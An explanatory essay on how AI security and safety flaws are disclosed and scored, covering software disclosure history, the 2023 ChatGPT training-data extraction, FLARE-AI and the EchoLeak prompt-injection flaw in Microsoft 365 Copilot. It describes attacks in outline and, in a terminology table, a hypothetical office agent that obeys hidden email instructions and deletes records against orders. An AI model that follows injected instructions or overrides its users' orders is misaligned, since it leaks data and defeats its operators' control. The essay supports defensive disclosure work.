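# How AI security and safety findings are disclosed, exaggerated and dismissed

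## How software flaws are reported and scored, and why AI is harder

Flaw disclosure means telling others about a weakness or harmful behaviour found in a computer system. Software security has had fairly settled procedures for it since about 2000, and AI companies have mostly borrowed them. Researchers, firms and ordinary users now report that a chatbot leaks private data, that a model will produce what its developer trained it to refuse, or that an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line) has damaged files it was asked to organise. Some of these reports describe real dangers, others are exaggerated, and developers sometimes dismiss reports that turn out to be right.

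Anyone handling an AI security or safety finding has to work out who should hear about it and when, how serious it is, and what caused it. Software makers and hackers fought for years over the same three questions about software flaws before they reached answers most of them could accept.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early days of computer networks, people who found a security flaw in a program told its maker privately and waited. CERT, a clearing house set up in 1988 and now called CERT/CC, formalized this practice. Its staff at Carnegie Mellon University checked each report, alerted the vendor (the company that makes the product) and published the flaw once a fix existed. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that vendors had no reason to hurry, because nothing came out until they had finished. Many flaws went unfixed for years,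 and some vendors threatened the researchers who had found them.

Critics of the arrangement wanted "full disclosure", meaning that the finder publishes the details for everyone. They met mainly on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993 and at first did not moderate. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, describe how its members shamed software companies, above all Microsoft, into action. In 1997 a developer named Jeremy Allison released a tool that exposed weak password protection in Windows NT. Most of the security community agreed that it exploited a security flaw. Microsoft replied that the problem was "not a security flaw" and that customers should guard their administrator accounts better. Microsoft thus shifted the blame from the product to the people running it, and AI companies can do the same.

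The dispute over publishing details of software flaws intensified in 2001, after a worm called Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Critics blamed the security firm eEye for describing the flaw in too much detail. *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (Levy, 2001) defended publication because it gives everyone a chance to fix the flaw. In October, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing such details "information anarchy".

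Schneier answered with a graph of the danger from a vulnerability (a weakness that an attacker can exploit) over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw and jumps when someone writes an automatic tool that unskilled attackers can run. It falls once a patch exists, but never to zero, because many users don't install patches. Schneier called the area under the line the "window of exposure", and a good policy makes it small. Publishing a flaw increases the danger but ends it sooner than secrecy, which may let a smaller danger last for years. Which is better depends on whether vendors fix flaws without public pressure and whether attackers already know about them. Schneier thought experience had settled both questions in favour of publishing. Even so, he wanted vendors to get a few weeks' warning, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix.

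Most of the industry adopted coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC used to wait for patches, but Menke (2000) reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* that it would start publishing on that 45-day schedule whether or not the vendor had a fix ready. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still includes this rule, but allows earlier publication when attackers are already exploiting the flaw and later publication when the fix requires changing a standard.

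The better-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters. Google Project Zero (2019) explained that its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors set the date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities that the team reported under the deadline between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The other 60 became public without a patch. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group, and a lone researcher can't pressure a vendor the way Google can, but the contrast with the earlier decade is large.

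Companies also began to pay for reports through bug bounties, programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. A University of Fribourg chronology dates the first to 10 October 1995, when Netscape offered rewards for bugs in a test version of its web browser. According to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*, the usual reward stayed at about $500 until Google offered $1,337 in 2010 and set off a bidding war. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how a few large intermediaries, including HackerOne and Bugcrowd, now run many of these programmes.

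### One bug, from report to patch

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a document viewer sets aside too little memory for long file names, so a specially made file can overwrite adjacent memory and run an attacker's code.

On day 0 the researcher who noticed this sends the vendor a technical description, a sample file that triggers the crash, and notice of a 90-day deadline. If the researcher works for Project Zero, the team also announces the report within about a week, under a trial that Willis (2025) announced. It names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. The vendor's engineers open the sample file, watch the program crash and find the faulty line. They release a patch on day 60, and the researcher publishes the details on day 90, which gives users 30 days to install it. If the vendor had missed the deadline, the researcher would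 still have published on day 90, unless a patch was due within the next two weeks.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. It began in 1999 with about 1,500 entries. Many vendors are allowed to assign identifiers to bugs in their own products. CERT/CC prefers that they do, and assigns one itself when a vendor can't or won't. In CERT/CC's workflow, the finished record then goes to the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST. Companies' scanning tools look up the version of each program they find, and administrators learn which programs need updating.

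US federal rules tell agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out that people read "known" as "in the national database", which only lists vulnerabilities that have a CVE number. Agencies therefore leave a weakness without a number off their lists of what to patch. The CVE catalogue's rules on what qualifies are loose, and they favour the maker. Anything the product's owner calls a vulnerability must count as one, whereas something with a bad effect that an outsider reports may or may not count.

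### What a severity score measures

To decide which bugs to fix first, security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns judgements about a vulnerability into a score from 0 to 10. Under the current version, scores of 9.0 and above are critical, and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high. The score measures severity, meaning how much damage an attacker could do by exploiting the vulnerability and how easily. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Risk also depends on whether anyone is likely to attack and on what the machine holds. A vulnerability scored 9.8 in a program on one disconnected laboratory computer may matter less than one scored 6.5 on a payroll server that criminals are already probing.

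The scoring system can include that context. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, explained that vendors and researchers supply the base score, while only the organisation using the product can supply the rest. The national database has published only the base score, so scores in headlines usually lack the context.

The score may also come from the vendor. NIST used to add its own score to every entry in its vulnerability database, which gave readers a second opinion. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer routinely score vulnerabilities that the submitting body had already scored. When that body is the vendor, the only official score now often comes from the company with the most to lose from a high one. One long-standing check on vendors who withhold details is the database's practice of assuming the worst. A vulnerability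 with no published details gets a 10.0, so the maximum score can mean either an extremely severe flaw or a lack of information.

### Where AI strains the procedure

All of this depends on three properties of the document-viewer bug: the sample file crashes the program every time, one company owns the faulty code, and rewriting a few lines removes the fault.

Many bugs in AI products are ordinary software flaws. Spring and colleagues mention a memory error in TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, that received a CVE number like any other. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), an analysis of AI vendors' bounty and disclosure policies, found that 82% had no policy specific to AI. Most vendors seem to think existing rules are enough, which isn't unreasonable. The analysis also found that vendors are more likely to accept an AI problem when it is described in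 terms of the security rule it breaks, and more likely to exclude it when it is given a fashionable label, so some of the difference in what they accept comes from wording. Weaknesses in the models themselves are harder cases.

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 200 tries. An engineer who receives the report and tries the prompt 20 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the problem, and may close the report in good faith. If users sent that prompt a million times a day, they would get the dangerous answer about 5,000 times. Repairs are hard to check for the same reason. Schneier argued that demonstration code is the only way to verify that a patch works, but one clean run of a model proves almost nothing. It would take about 600 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in 200.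 This is why Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports to state how often the bad output appears, which a single screenshot can't show.

The same weakness often turns up in several companies' models, because the companies build them in similar ways. In software, a broken cryptographic algorithm similarly affects every program that uses it, but Spring and colleagues thought the last major case was probably in 2008, so the people who handle reports have had little practice with shared flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same problem. The finder has to contact each company, and each extra recipient could leak the report. Partly for that reason, Project Zero normally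 shares its reports only with the responsible vendor, whereas CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can help. CERT/CC's approach looks better suited to a weakness that many models share. In 2026 its staff began taking AI reports through a new shared form, and they can issue CVE numbers for them, according to Lauren McIlvenny, a Carnegie Mellon University security researcher quoted in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

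AI flaws are also harder to repair. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so no engineer can point to the line that produced a bad answer. Retraining can make the answer rarer, but a rephrased question may still produce it, and the model's behaviour may change elsewhere. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix the flaw only partly and cost money or reduce performance, and that disclosures should therefore put more weight on mitigations. Mitigations, such as a filter in front of a chatbot, reduce the damage but leave the weakness in place.

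Software has had this problem too. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) gives the example of Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors with no general fix. Project Zero, which had extended its deadline for only 10 of some 2,100 reports, gave Spectre and a related weakness 216 days. Such cases are rare in software but may be normal for AI models. AI companies do have one advantage when a model runs on their own servers, because an improvement reaches every user at once without anyone having to install it. They can't update copies that people have already downloaded this way.

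A deadline is also harder to defend when attackers can use the finding as it is. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed bugs by arguing that attackers gain little, since turning one of its reports into a working attack takes a lot of further skill and labour. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse, may be a paragraph of ordinary English that anyone can paste. That makes it much closer to the ready-made attack tools that even Schneier didn't want people to hand out. But keeping a jailbreak secret for long protects users only if few others are likely to find it, and people swap jailbreaks on social media all the time.

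Finally, an AI system can cause harm without an attacker. The CVE programme recognises three kinds of damage: exposing secrets, altering records and knocking services offline. A chatbot that gives a distressed person bad advice does none of these, so the advice gets no number or score, however many people receive it.

### What went wrong, and whose fault it was

Because of such cases, people who work on AI reporting use "flaw", a broader term than "vulnerability", for any property of an AI system that can cause harm or break the system's stated rules, with or without an attacker. An imaginary office assistant, an AI agent that reads a company's mail and edits its files, can illustrate this and related terms.

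| Term | Meaning | The office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker can exploit | It obeys orders that a stranger has hidden in an email, a trick called prompt injection |
| Flaw | Any property that can cause harm or break the system's rules, vulnerabilities included | It makes up deadlines when staff ask about a contract |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it | One afternoon it sends the payroll to an outsider |
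| Misconfiguration | An error in how someone set the system up | An administrator connects it to the real files instead of a practice copy |
| Misalignment | A disposition of the model to act against what its developers or users intend | Under orders to delete nothing, it deletes records that slow down its task |

Some authors speak of misalignment only if the model knew it was acting against those intentions, which is much harder to establish.

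In ordinary software, finding a misconfiguration mostly ends the investigation. Spring and colleagues give the example of an administrator who leaves a Linux computer's system directory open for anyone to change. Linux itself has no flaw, so the administrator corrects the setting, and the error usually gets no CVE number. With an agent, there may be more to investigate. The wrong connection explains how the office assistant reached the real files, but not why it deleted records after being told not to. A developer who fixes only the connection may meet the same behaviour somewhere else. An outsider can just as easily make the opposite mistake, blaming the deletion on malice when the assistant had good reason to believe the files were practice copies.

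### Who gains from a finding

The people who answer these questions usually have a stake in the answer. Researchers want credit. Schneier defended them but still called publishing a vulnerability "a play for publicity", and Heiser (2001), in *Full Disclosure?*, thought the ideal of full disclosure was a respectable cover for self-serving behaviour. Money also encourages exaggeration. Bounties generally rise with severity, so hunters have a reason to describe a moderate bug as a grave one, especially if they depend on the income. *Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, describes bounty hunters as gig workers with little job security. But these motives also lead people to find and report flaws. A researcher who expects no credit or payment for doing so may never look, or may sell the finding to someone who would misuse it.

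Frightening discoveries are good advertising for companies that sell security. Schneier was tired of firms that published vulnerabilities to push their own products, though he added that a selfish motive doesn't make the information bad. It is sensible to ask such a firm for evidence that others can check, such as a working demonstration or confirmation from the maker of the affected product.

Software makers used to have a clear interest in denying flaws, because news of a flaw was bad for business and denying it was cheaper than fixing it. An AI laboratory has conflicting incentives. If it reports that its own model deceived a tester or broke into a computer, it may lose customers and attract regulators. But the report also advertises the model's capabilities, earns the company a reputation for candour, and may support its case for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. These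 incentives vary with the kind of finding. A laboratory will probably play down a leak of customers' conversations, which only makes its product look worse, but it has some reason to publicise a dangerous capability, which can also attract buyers. An outsider therefore can't tell from the incentives alone whether a given laboratory has overstated or understated a result.

Journalists have tight deadlines and need readers, and a machine that turned on its makers is a better story than a test computer that someone forgot to disconnect. Reporters also often have little to go on besides the announcement from the company or researcher making the claim. The details that most affect how serious a finding is, such as how often the behaviour occurred or what the testers had told the model to do, are also the easiest to cut.

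Sceptics also have something to gain, though their motives get less scrutiny. Playing down an alarm earns them a reputation for good sense, and some have a published position or a competing product to protect. If most alarms are exaggerated, a person who dismisses all of them will usually be right without examining any. When that person is wrong, the people harmed are the users of a system that nobody repaired.

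## The GPT-3.5 data leak and the proposals for AI flaw reports

In July 2023 a researcher noticed that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, answered one kind of odd request with long stretches of unrelated text. Some of it was text that the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had memorised in training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reported that $200 worth of requests had produced more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They included code, whole poems and the contact details of dozens of real people. OpenAI has long since replaced the model, and the case is now mainly interesting for how the researchers handled what they found.

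Language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and they store some passages verbatim. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further to behave as a helpful assistant, which seemed to have stopped it from repeating them. With established extraction methods, only 0.02% of its output was copied, less than for any other model the team tested. The odd request raised the rate about 150-fold. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, the team compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of public web text, and counted a passage as copied only if at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row matched. This test was cautious, and the researchers found nearly twice as many copies when they searched Google by hand for a sample of 494 outputs.

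Milad Nasr came across the behaviour on 11 July while working on something else. According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers didn't understand what they had found until 31 July, when they first matched the output against a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, waited 90 days, and published on 28 November. They also sent early drafts to the makers of the public models they had studied, such as Mistral and LLaMA.

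The team had taken the 90-day period from software security, and few people who found flaws in chatbots followed a similar practice. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) reports that they usually either email the developer and never hear what happened to the report, or post the flaw on social media to shame the company. Shayne Longpre of MIT calls the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

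Even the orderly disclosure depended on luck. In early August 2023 several other people discovered the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it publicly, but like the team at first, they didn't realise that the text came from the training data. For 90 days the researchers were mostly withholding the explanation for behaviour that was already public. A reader who searched for the text online could have worked out where it came from and ended OpenAI's head start.

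The blog post also distinguishes an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. OpenAI could easily block the strange request with a filter, or train the model to refuse it. But the memorised text would still be in the model, and a very different request might extract it. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), still stressed the limits of the safeguards against such leaks.

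This distinction affects who needs to hear about the flaw. The odd request worked on no other commercial model the team tried, so only OpenAI needed to hear about the exploit. The vulnerability concerned the whole industry, because every model in the study had memorised some of its training text.

### Three proposals

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, set out a plan to make this kind of handling routine. It proposed that researchers file standard flaw reports, that developers run disclosure programmes and protect the people who use them, and that a central body pass on flaws that affect many companies. Its 34 authors included Nicholas Carlini, who helped find the GPT-3.5 leak. They came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

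Under the standard report's rules of engagement, researchers must do no harm to users, protect people's privacy and report responsibly. The privacy rule is awkward in a case like the ChatGPT leak, because the researchers had to collect some personal details to prove that the model gave them out. The form is fairly short, and the table below uses the 2023 finding to fill in the main fields that Longpre and Appel list.

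| Field | Entry for the 2023 finding |
|---|---|
| System | ChatGPT, model GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's interface for developers |
| Timestamps | Odd output on 11 July 2023; match with training data on 31 July |
| Description | The model repeats passages of its training text word for word, some with personal details |
| How to reproduce it | The exact request, the settings, and the method for matching output against web text |
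| How often it happens | With the most effective request, over 5% of the output is copied; 16.9% of the outputs checked contain memorised personal details |
| Policy violated | An implied one: OpenAI had trained a similar model, GPT-4, to refuse requests for training data |
| Tags for setting priorities | Privacy; requires a deliberate attacker; affects people whose details are on the web |

Most of this report is easy to fill in, and an engineer at OpenAI could have started work from it. The frequency is the entry most likely to mislead. The 16.9% is a share of the outputs the researchers provoked, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that one in six of all ChatGPT answers gave away somebody's phone number. The researchers knew of nobody who had noticed the leak before them, although 100 million people used ChatGPT every week. The rate also depended on the wording of the request. The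 most effective version worked more than 100 times as well as the least effective. Longpre and Appel want reports to give the frequency "for relevant prompts", but the person filing the report chooses which prompts are relevant, so a finder who wants attention and a company that wants calm could give different frequencies that are both accurate.

The group recommended that developers run a disclosure programme with a proper reporting interface, where a researcher can stay anonymous and still talk to the company while it reproduces and repairs the flaw. Many companies offered only an email address. The programme should accept safety problems as well as security ones, and include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. Without one, a researcher has to worry about terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection".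 On a broad reading, the ban on data collection would cover the ChatGPT team's bulk gathering of the model's output. A month before the proposal, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

People with bad intentions might claim to be researchers to get the protection of a safe harbour. Under the proposal, a company therefore gives up legal action only if it has no evidence that the researcher broke its rules. But the company decides whether the researcher followed those rules, which may not reassure someone whose findings are about to embarrass it. The company's promise also can't stop a prosecutor, or a stranger whose address appears in the model's output, from taking legal action.

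The third proposal, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would receive reports and forward them to everyone who might have to act. That could include training data suppliers, model developers, the sites that host models and the firms that build products on them. The centre would inform the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. In 2023 Nasr's team did this work themselves, choosing the recipients and setting a single date for all of them.

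### FLARE-AI

Some of the same people then built a working form for reporting AI flaws, FLARE-AI, and released it on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration website with open-source code (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

Of the 12 reporting systems they had first compared, four belonged to AI developers (one each to Anthropic and Google, and two to OpenAI). Three belonged to security bodies: CERT/CC, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and MITRE, a non-profit that runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. The other five were the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database, the AIAAIC repository of AI controversies, Mozilla's bounty platform 0DIN and a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The comparison covered which products and problems each system accepts, how it classifies them, how many fields its form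 has, and what happens to a report afterwards.

The systems had little in common. OpenAI's bounty form had 7 fields and the ATLAS form had 53. Only three of the 12 let reporters stay anonymous, while eight had a way to share reports with other organisations and nine offered a way to publish them. Most collected little about the model beyond its name, although developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the country, and whether the person used a website, a developer interface or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google had a field for whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, information that recipients called critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

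A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even when it is evidence, so if the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard), and the type determines which fields appear next. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

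Even these simple questions can be hard to answer. An attacker could clearly have used the ChatGPT leak, but whether it had "caused harm" by August 2023 depends on whether showing a stranger's phone number to a researcher counts. The FLARE-AI paper includes a sample report about a different attack, in which researchers recovered some of the weights of OpenAI models. It lists testing as how the flaw was discovered but classifies the flaw as a high-severity real-world incident, so a database that counted such entries as harm would include research findings.

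Once the reporter has named the affected model, the site suggests recipients, such as the developer, a coordinator and one or more incident databases. The reporter can change the selection, and can also download the report and send it by hand. FLARE-AI produces reports in a format that other organisations' software can read, so nobody has to retype them. It doesn't keep a central store of reports.

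A report for CERT/CC goes into VINCE, the platform its staff use to coordinate responses to software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's experts review the report and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the other companies affected. At launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the site gave the reporter a file and a list of places to send it.

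There is little evidence so far that any of this works. Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some of the security researchers among them used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. Their complaints led to practical changes, such as an "unknown" option for people who can't tell which model they were using. The team also split the severity rating in two, one for individuals and one for society, because a slight tendency to flatter users may matter little to one person but a great deal across millions. These sessions tested whether people could use the form, and the team has left it to later work to test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

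### Problems with passing flaws on

Sending one report to many companies only makes sense if the flaw affects them. Ruth Appel, a lead author on the 2025 proposal, told Stanford HAI that flaws often carry over between models with similar training data or designs. That is a reason to suspect a shared flaw, but someone still has to check. The finder can try the attack on other companies' models, but this costs money and may break those companies' terms. The developer who receives the report can't easily test a rival's product either, and gains nothing by warning the rival. FLARE-AI starts from the models that the reporter names, so the reporter makes the first decision, perhaps without ever having used the others. During the consultation, researchers weren't sure whether to select every affected model separately.

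A coordinator with its own testers seems best placed to decide, and CERT/CC has done something similar. In April 2025 it published a single note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services. The ChatGPT leak would have been harder to handle. A coordinator that tried the same request on other commercial models would probably have found nothing and stopped there, although those models may well have memorised text that a different request could extract. To catch this, the coordinator would have to look for the weakness behind the attack, which takes researchers about as skilled as those who found the leak.

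The risk of a leak also grows with every recipient. If each had a 1% chance of leaking the attack before the fix, the chance of at least one leak among twelve would be about 11%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and they cite as an advantage that FLARE-AI stores none centrally. This limits the damage from a breach of the website, but every recipient still has a copy. Their design for connecting recipients reduces the danger further by sending the full technical details to developers and only the public part of the report to incident databases.

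Companies may be more nervous about giving competitors a working attack on their own product. The ChatGPT case is mildly reassuring, because several of the people who found the attack worked for Google DeepMind, and they held it for almost four months without misusing it against a rival's main product. But they were researchers with reputations to protect, and a rival's sales department might behave differently.

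If only one company is told about the flaw, the others stay exposed without knowing it. Early sharing probably does more good than harm when many people could find the jailbreak independently. The case for sharing is weaker when an attack is hard to discover and the other companies have no fix ready. The coordinator could then describe the weakness to them in general terms and withhold the exact request until they have a defence.

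Zhu and colleagues estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a researcher a day or more, and FLARE-AI aims to cut this to a single submission. But easier reporting shifts work to the recipients, who have to read the reports. If 1,000 reports each went to 12 recipients, and each recipient spent half an hour per report, they would use 6,000 working hours, about three years of one person's time. A single centre that checked every report before forwarding it would need 500 hours at the same rate. Security researchers also warned the FLARE-AI team about near-duplicates, reports of the same flaw with slightly different prompts, which a filter for exact copies would miss.

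Central checking is therefore much cheaper overall, but no single company has an obvious reason to pay for it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks by a common standard, alert every affected laboratory at the same time, and pay finders from a fund that the laboratories contribute to. The clearinghouse would depend on the companies whose products it grades. Public money would avoid that conflict of interest, and CERT/CC's long record suggests that a body outside the industry can do this kind of work.

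### What developers had adopted by late 2026

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also surveyed the reporting channels. Both have a stake in the matter, since Rich Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

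Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The ChatGPT leak suggests that both are partly right, because OpenAI could quickly block the known request but dealing with the memorised text would take much longer. But users can't usefully report either kind of problem through a feedback button, because it has no place to describe the method.

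OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their bounties for jailbreaks that bear on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons to sign non-disclosure agreements, whose terms some researchers dispute. It is unclear whether someone who has signed may warn another company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. The 2025 proposal recommended nearly the opposite for flaws that affect more than one company's models.

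In mid-2026, Anthropic set up the disclosure programme closest to the one proposed. It runs on HackerOne and covers jailbreaks that get Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of danger in one model. Anthropic launched it after the US government had cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to that pressure. If they are right, other developers may not follow until they face similar pressure.

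In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research, which takes effect only when a company adopts it. CyberScoop reported that the promise builds on a US Justice Department policy, by then about four years old, against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's version also covers people who study safety problems and other unintended behaviour in AI systems.

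The coordination centre doesn't yet exist as proposed, though parts of it do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about such weaknesses, but outsiders can't see how often they do. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (August 2026) reported on a new industry group's draft guidelines, written mainly by Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat. The draft would create a confidential channel for reporting incidents and near misses involving AI agents, and the group would notify the affected parties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on FLARE-AI, but this doesn't commit them to anything.

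Even if reports reached every affected company, the recipients would need a common way to judge how bad a flaw is. Anthropic has worked with industry partners to draft a scale for hacking-related jailbreaks. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can put it to use, and how easily others could find it. The scale doesn't rate how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, so one that defeats five developers' safeguards can get the same score as one that works only on Fable 5.

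## Scoring an AI agent's vulnerability: EchoLeak and the OWASP formula

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could pick up the email as background material, follow the instructions and send private data to the outsider. The finders named this prompt injection flaw EchoLeak, and its CVE number is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

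Aim Labs, a security research group, found the flaw and reported several related attacks to Microsoft's Security Response Center, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability*. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows. By then it had fixed the problem. Customers did not have to install anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

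Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, administrators had no installed version to look up, and the CVE entry has a dash in place of a version number. The entry still gave the public an official record of the flaw, which Microsoft could have fixed without telling anyone.

### How one flaw got two scores

Both scores use version 3.1 of CVSS, in which the scorer makes eight choices about a vulnerability, together called a vector. Intruder, a security company, lists the 7.5 vector on its page *CVE-2025-32711* and labels the score "primary", which is the national database's usual label for its own analysis.

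| Metric | What the scorer decides | Microsoft (9.3) | National database (7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | Whether the attacker needs an account on the system | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None | None |
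| Scope | Whether the damage reaches systems beyond the faulty one | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much secret information leaks | High | High |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | Low | None |
| Availability | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | None | None |

The first four metrics describe how easy the attack is, and both scorers chose the worst value for each. An attacker could send the email from anywhere and needed no account at the victim's company. The value "none" for user interaction is debatable, because somebody at the company had to ask Copilot a question before anything happened. But they would have done that anyway, and they didn't have to click on anything suspicious. If the scorers had counted the question as interaction, Microsoft's score would have fallen to 8.2 and the database's to 6.5, which is medium severity. The newer version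 4.0 has a middle value, "passive", for people who take part without knowing it.

The scorers also agreed that a lot of secret information could leak and that Copilot would keep running. They disagreed about scope and integrity, and neither vector comes with an explanation. Scope depends on whether the damage crosses from one system into another. It does if Copilot is the faulty system and the mailboxes and files it reads are separate systems with their own access rules, but not if they all count as one system. Microsoft may have rated integrity "low" because the attacker could influence what Copilot did, while the database's scorers may have considered the flaw only a leak.

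CVSS assigns a number to each choice. For both scorers, the first four choices give an exploitability score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The database's impact score is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6, which brings its total to 7.5. Microsoft's impact score is higher, at about 4.7, because it includes some loss of integrity and because a changed scope uses a steeper formula. A changed scope also multiplies the total by 1.08, so Microsoft's score is (4.7 + 3.9) × 1.08, or 9.3. Changing only the scope would have given 8.6, and changing only the integrity rating would have given 8.2, neither of which is high enough to be "critical".

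Microsoft's vector also has three optional entries, which record that exploit code was unproven, that an official fix existed and that the vendor had confirmed the flaw. Together they lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, which is high rather than critical. The Hacker News reported only the higher score.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated EchoLeak by a third method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses the rater's answers to a few questions to decide how urgently to act. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists CISA's answers from 14 June: no known exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and "total" technical impact. SSVC's "total" also covers attacks that let someone read everything on a system, so it can apply even though both CVSS vectors treated Copilot as still running.

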